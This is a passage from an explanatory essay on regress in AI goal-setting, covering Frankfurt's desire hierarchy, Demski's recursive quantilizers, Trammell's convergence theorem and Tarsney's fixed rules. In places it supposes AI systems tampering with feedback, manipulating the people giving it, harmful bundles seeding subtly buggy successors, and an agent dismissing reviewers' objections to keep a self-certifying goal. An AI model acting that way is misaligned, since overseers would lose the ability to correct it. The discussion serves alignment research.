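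The utility function u is also the same on both sides, and the proof depends on this. If the evening self maximised something else, Knowledge of Decision Procedure would be false, and the morning self might have good reason to install the patch. The theorem explains why an agent would leave alone a successor that shares its goals, but it doesn't test the goals themselves. If u gives weight to the self-certifying goal g3, the agent will trust its later self to pursue g3 just as it trusts that self to deliver the parcel. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski expects that researchers could solve all the problems in this area without learning much about when people can trust AI systems, because the results mainly concern agents whose values are "entirely pinned down". Dai's original post treats translating a person's preferences faithfully into the agent's as a separate major open problem.

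## Goals about goals

The agents in the last section never questioned their utility function. An agent that does question its goals needs a standard for judging them. If it is unsure about that standard too, it needs another one for choosing among standards, and so on. *A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about self-correction. To correct its failures at a task, an agent has to assess its performance. But assessment is another task that can go wrong, so the agent must also be able to correct its assessments, and no finite system can complete the series. The regress could stop at feedback from the environment, at some ability that the agent takes for granted, or at self-correction that is imperfect but good enough, though each option has a drawback.

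### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt described a hierarchy of this kind for people in the essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires, including desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. He takes the drug anyway, but he can say that the force moving him is not really his own. The other doesn't care which of his desires moves him, and Frankfurt calls him a *wanton*. A wanton may be very good at working out how to get what he wants, so by this test an agent that maximises its utility function very well but has no view about that function is also a wanton.

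Frankfurt sees no theoretical limit to the number of levels of desire. Only "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue" prevents someone from refusing to identify with any desire until they have formed a higher-level desire in favor of it.

Gary Watson asked why the higher desire should have any special authority, since it is just one more desire, and a person could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his cravings. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) distinguishes valuing from desiring by their sources, not their levels. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking that this would be good in any way. In Watson's decision-theoretic terms, David Hume's view is that reason only calculates the expected value of each action from an initial set of values, while on Plato's view reason also determines what is valuable. The utility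 maximisers of the last section fit Hume's description. An agent built on Plato's model would judge its goals directly, without a stack of desires, but it could still judge them wrongly and would need some way to detect its mistakes.

Frankfurt answers the question of authority by arguing that a decisive commitment ends the series. If someone wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly say that no further question arises, because the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Frankfurt later compared this to checking a sum, where a person who is confident that more checks would give the same answer has a good reason to stop.

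But a sum has a right answer, which more checks would tend to confirm. Deciding to ask no more questions about a desire leaves those questions unanswered. Frankfurt himself allows that people may form their second-order preferences capriciously and irresponsibly. A decisive commitment is a kind of fixed point, since every higher level gives the same result. It has the same weakness as the self-certifying goal g3, because a commitment to the opposite desire would have been equally secure.

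### Learning at every level

Demski (2020), in *Learning Normativity*, argues that an artificial agent should treat every level as open to correction. The argument has five premises:

1. No feedback is perfect. People mislabel examples, give poor demonstrations and state rules that have exceptions.
2. No *loss function*, the formula that scores a learning system's errors, is perfect at any level. Designers cannot write down human values exactly. If they have the system learn those values, they must specify how it should learn, and a mistake there can lead it to tamper with its feedback or manipulate the people who give it. If the system learns how to learn, the same problem returns one level up.
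3. Each further level is still worth learning, because people can give approximate guidance there too.
4. Some faults show only in how a system reaches its answers, so people need to be able to criticise its reasoning as well as its results.
5. If a separate level receives these criticisms and adjusts everything else, nothing adjusts that level.

Demski concludes that one level should accept feedback about itself, including feedback about how it handles feedback.

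The motivating example is how children learn a language. Adults make mistakes, and linguists still cannot state all the rules, yet nearly every child learns to tell correct usage from mistakes. No text, rule or speaker is the final authority. Nobody could teach infinitely many levels one at a time, so learning at one level has to carry over to others. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is a good starting rule at almost every level.

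*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski's follow-up, illustrates the fifth premise with a two-level learning system. First-level hypotheses predict data, and second-level hypotheses predict which first-level hypotheses are harmful. People can train the second level by labelling harmful first-level hypotheses. But they can't give feedback on the second-level hypotheses, which are harmful just as often, so the top level goes unjudged, as it does in Tarski's hierarchy.

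The premises support a weaker conclusion than Demski's, because a level can be imperfect and still be good enough to leave alone. Demski sets aside the question of whether getting "99% of the way" would be enough for safety. In a 2021 Alignment Forum review, Jérémy, working with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, points out that Demski never argues that the original post's requirements are critical to safety. Jérémy also objects to the language example, because journalists and novelists follow different norms, which often conflict, and no single ideal of correct usage underlies them. If goals are like this, a system that learns at every level may have no single target to approach.

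### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's attempt to build such a system starts from the *quantilizer*, an agent that limits how much it optimises because its value function may be wrong. It needs a value function, a "safe" distribution of options that rarely includes a disaster, and a percentage. Suppose the delivery agent has a model of how human drivers plan their routes, and one in 10,000 of these plans is disastrous. The agent ranks the plans by its value function and picks one at random from the best 10%. Even if its value function wrongly ranks every disastrous plan in the top 10%, its chance of picking one is only 1 in 1,000.

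The value function, the safe distribution and the percentage may all need correction, so a *recursive* quantilizer selects them by quantilizing too. Each candidate is a bundle that contains an output (such as a plan), a value function, a safe distribution and a percentage. A single step works like this:

1. Draw three bundles at random from the current distribution.
2. Take the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the percentage from the last.
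3. Quantilize with these three ingredients. The result is a new bundle.

A distribution is *stationary* if the new bundles follow the same distribution as the ones that produced them. Further selection then leaves the distribution unchanged, so a single distribution replaces an infinite hierarchy of levels. People can give feedback on a plan, a value function, or how one bundle evaluates another. The system treats all this feedback as evidence about which bundles are good, and then about which starting distributions lead to good bundles.

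However, a process like this can have "lots of crazy fixed points", as Demski puts it. Suppose, for example, that there are only two kinds of bundle, A and B. Each kind has a value function that ranks its own kind higher, a safe distribution that is half A and half B, and a percentage of 50%. If the value function comes from an A bundle, the top half of the safe distribution is all A bundles, so the new bundle is an A. Likewise, a value function from a B bundle produces a B. The proportion of A bundles therefore never changes, whether or not they are any good, so every proportion from 0% to 100% is a fixed point.

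Demski identifies two main flaws. First, someone has to decide how to translate each piece of feedback into evidence about bundles, and that translation is then permanent. Second, even if the system learns a better way to interpret feedback, it still responds in the same way to feedback people give it directly. A commenter on the post suggested that the system treat everything its designers provide, even its source code, as a message from someone trying to communicate. It could then recognise an error in its own code as an error. Demski replied that this would build in one particular model of communication, which the system might never get beyond, and the commenter largely agreed.

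The other flaw is that harmful bundles in the starting distribution could select innocent-looking successors that contain subtle bugs, and then disappear. Criticising the harmful bundles would achieve nothing, because the stationary distribution no longer contains them. People could remove them from the starting distribution, but the system would not learn to distrust whatever else behaves the same way, since nothing selected the starting bundles. The starting distribution is therefore a top level after all. Demski's only suggestion is to represent the system's beliefs as probabilities over stationary distributions, but nobody knows how to find those distributions without running code that may be harmful.

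The 2021 review also argues that when any level judges itself, the result depends heavily on the system's initial assumptions, and different self-examining processes may not reach the same conclusions. It adds that the post leaves basic terms such as "feedback" and "process" undefined.

### The case for a fixed top level

Designers could instead keep one level fixed and make it as simple as possible. They can analyse a short rule that never changes and perhaps prove something about every system that runs under it. It is much harder to prove anything about a rule that the system may rewrite. For example, the theorem about the delivery agent and its evening self requires the agent to be certain which decision rule it will use.

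A fixed level also protects the agent's ability to accept correction. A commenter on *Four Motivations* imagines a system with a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts, judges it and modifies the system, occasionally including itself. The commenter notes that this component might remove its own ability to make further good changes, but expects that designers could overcome this problem. A component that cannot modify itself doesn't have the problem.

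Even an agent that revises its own goals must keep something fixed. In the comments under Demski's *Normativity* (2020), a reader called Bunthut objects that a fixed point exists only within some formal system, whose assumptions the agent cannot then revise. Bunthut argues that an agent that really could revise anything would have only physical limits, so no standard of rationality could constrain it. Demski replies that the hardware of a programmable computer is fixed but imposes very few assumptions on the programs it runs. Solomonoff induction imposes more, because it can learn almost any pattern but can never learn that Bayes' rule is the wrong way to compare hypotheses. Demski wants a system that assumes more than the hardware does but less than Solomonoff induction.

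After this concession, the two sides mainly disagree about how much to hold fixed. A simple top level has no higher level to evaluate it, like the highest level in Tarski's hierarchy, and it may guarantee less than it seems to. If the fixed rule is only "learn goals from feedback", designers could understand the rule completely and still know very little about the goals a system would learn from it.

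### When the levels converge

The levels might also determine an answer together, even though none of them is certain. Philip Trammell proved in 2021 that this happens under some conditions.

Suppose the agent is unsure whether a goal is worth 10 or 0, and also unsure how to combine the two values. A hopeful rule gives the higher value a weight of 3/4 and the lower one 1/4, which yields 7.5. A cautious rule reverses the weights, which yields 2.5. The agent is also unsure how to combine these two new values, so it applies the same two rules again.

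| Level | Hopeful rule | Cautious rule | "Take the higher" | "Take the lower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 4.375 | 10 | 0 |
| limit | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The gap between the first two rules halves at each level, so both tend to 5. They still give different values at every finite level, but the agent can calculate the limit without working through each level and so value the goal at 5.

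The last two columns show a different agent, which is unsure whether to take the higher or lower value. Its two rules give 10 and 0 at every level, so they never converge.

Trammell's theorem excludes this pair of rules. It has the following conditions:

- At each level, the agent takes only finitely many rules seriously.
- Every rule gives a value to every option in every case, and all the values are on the same scale.
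- Every rule *compromises*. If the values from the level below differ, it returns something strictly between the lowest and the highest.
- The same rules apply at every level, and a small change in the values that a rule receives makes only a small change in its result.

If the last condition fails, the range of values might keep shrinking without closing, for example from 0–10 towards 4–6. The agent can then ask at level ω what to do about the remaining range, and continue through the ordinals. The range must close eventually, for the same reason that Kripke's process has to stop.

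The requirement to compromise is the hardest to accept. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in the rule "take the expected value" and 1% confident in the rule "take the lower value". The lower value stays at 0, so the expected value falls by 1% at each level and tends to 0. The second rule therefore determines the answer, even though the agent almost entirely rejects it. Trammell calls such rules "stubborn" and admits being unable to rule them out completely.

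Tarsney (2024), in *Metanormative Regress*, adds that some well-known rules don't meet the theorem's conditions. For instance, "Follow the theory you think most likely" adopts one theory's value rather than compromising. An ideal reasoner might also take infinitely many rules seriously, with no limit on the values they assign. Tarsney therefore considers the theorem important but not a general solution.

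Even when the levels converge, the limit depends on the rules. If the cautious rule in the example gave both values equal weight, the results would be 7.5 and 5, then 6.875 and 6.25, and they would tend to 6⅔ instead of 5. Agents using the two versions of the rule would each have a stable answer that their own standards support at every level, but they would value the same goal differently.

### A rule that applies without belief

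Tarsney uses the regress to argue that at least one rule about how to choose must be fixed, rather than apply only to agents that accept it.

1. A careful agent is never completely certain of such a rule, at any level.
2. To act on a rule that it doubts, it needs a higher rule that takes the doubt into account.
3. It doubts the higher rule too, and so on up.
4. So a careful agent is never permitted to do anything, even with unlimited time to think.

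Tarsney finds this unacceptable and concludes that some rule applies to agents whether or not they believe it.

Andrew Sepielli suggests a gentler solution, in which an agent can act on a rule as long as its doubts stay in the background. He wouldn't bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, but he can play a chord without deliberating. Tarsney replies that keeping doubts in the background doesn't make the act permissible, and Sepielli largely agrees that his suggestion solves only the psychological problem of how people manage to act.

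The fixed rule could be about what to do, such as "maximise welfare", but then the agent's moral doubts would make no difference. Tarsney prefers to fix the *enkratic principle*, which is roughly that agents should act on their beliefs about what they have reason to do. In Tarsney's working version, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected *choiceworthiness*, meaning the strength of the reasons for it. Suppose the delivery agent is 70% confident that speed matters most and 30% confident that safety does.

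| Route | Choiceworthiness if speed matters most | If safety matters most | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| South | 8 | −10 | 2.6 |

The agent goes north, although the theory it thinks is more likely to be true favours south. It may doubt that maximising expected choiceworthiness is the right way to decide, but this doubt does not change what it should do, so the regress stops at the second level.

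This solution suits an artificial agent in one respect, because designers can build the rule in. The agent can describe the rule, and even doubt it, while the rule keeps operating. But Tarsney's argument is about what rationality requires, while designers have to choose what to build, and they disagree about that.

In *The AI-design regress* (2025), Robinson argues that this disagreement starts the regress again. If people disagree about which moral decisions an AI system should make, its designers should look for a fair method rather than choose arbitrarily, but people also disagree about methods. Robinson's *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2023) sorts the options into three kinds: relying on a moral theory, looking for a compromise between the parties, or treating the pattern of disagreement as evidence about what is morally true. Robinson recommends choosing between them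 by their moral risks, but people may disagree about those too. The 2025 paper finds that the known ways of stopping the regress are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and proposes a new strategy for designers.

### Which fixed point?

Either verdict on g3 passes the agent's test, and when a level judges itself, the same can happen with everything the agent cares about. Demski notes in a comment under *Four Motivations* that how much such a system endorses a hypothesis can depend on how much it endorses that same hypothesis. Tarsney raises a similar objection to the idea that nobody can be wrong to do what they are certain is permissible. If that were true, a person's certainty would guarantee that they were right, however irrationally they had reached it, and no new evidence could count against it. An agent has no reason of its own to change a verdict that is stable in this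 way, but the verdict may still be wrong, so something other than stability has to select among the stable verdicts.

One candidate is the starting point, which already determines what Kripke's process and revision do with g3. Demski hopes for a *basin of attraction*, a range of good enough starting points from which a system would learn to interpret feedback well. A commenter under *Four Motivations* argues that small errors at the start should not matter, because a system that becomes self-consistent can end up in only a few separate states, and the path from start to end is presumably continuous.

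This argument proves too much. If the possible starting points form one continuous range and the end states are separate, a continuous process would lead from every starting point to the same end state. So if there are several end states, there must be boundaries where a tiny difference at the start decides the outcome. The problem is worse for the A and B bundles, because every difference in the starting mixture lasts forever.

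Designers could also rely on correction from outside, for example by giving human reviewers a say over g3. The exact wording of the new standard then matters a great deal:

| The agent endorses g3 if and only if | Verdicts that fit if the reviewers approve | Verdicts that fit if they disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| it endorses g3 and the reviewers approve | yes or no | no |
| it endorses g3 or the reviewers approve | yes | yes or no |
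| the reviewers approve | yes | no |

With the "and" version, the reviewers can veto the goal but cannot make the agent adopt it, and with the "or" version the reverse is true. Only the last version leaves the decision entirely to them, because it removes the self-reference and so makes g3 an ordinary grounded goal like g1.

But the reviewers may be wrong. Demski wants a system that can learn to discount some of its feedback, for instance when a person judges badly just before lunch. An agent that already endorsed g3 could use the same ability to dismiss every objection to g3 as a mistake. Demski accepts that a system that judges itself may reinterpret feedback in harmful ways. Designers can rule this out for g3 only by preventing the agent from revising some part of how it responds to correction, and that part is then a fixed level.

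The agent could also accept only the verdicts it would reach from every starting point, as it does when it acts on categorical verdicts in the revision theory. That leaves g3 open, which seems right, since nothing supports either verdict. But reaching the same verdict from every starting point shows only that the verdict doesn't depend on where the agent starts. The goal g5 ("the agent endorses g5 or rejects g5") passes this test even if pursuing it is pointless or harmful.

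The test is also hard to apply to a system that learns. Its possible starting points include absurd ones, such as a firm belief that all feedback is false, and very few verdicts would hold for all of them. Designers would have to limit the test to reasonable starting points, which requires a standard of what is reasonable.
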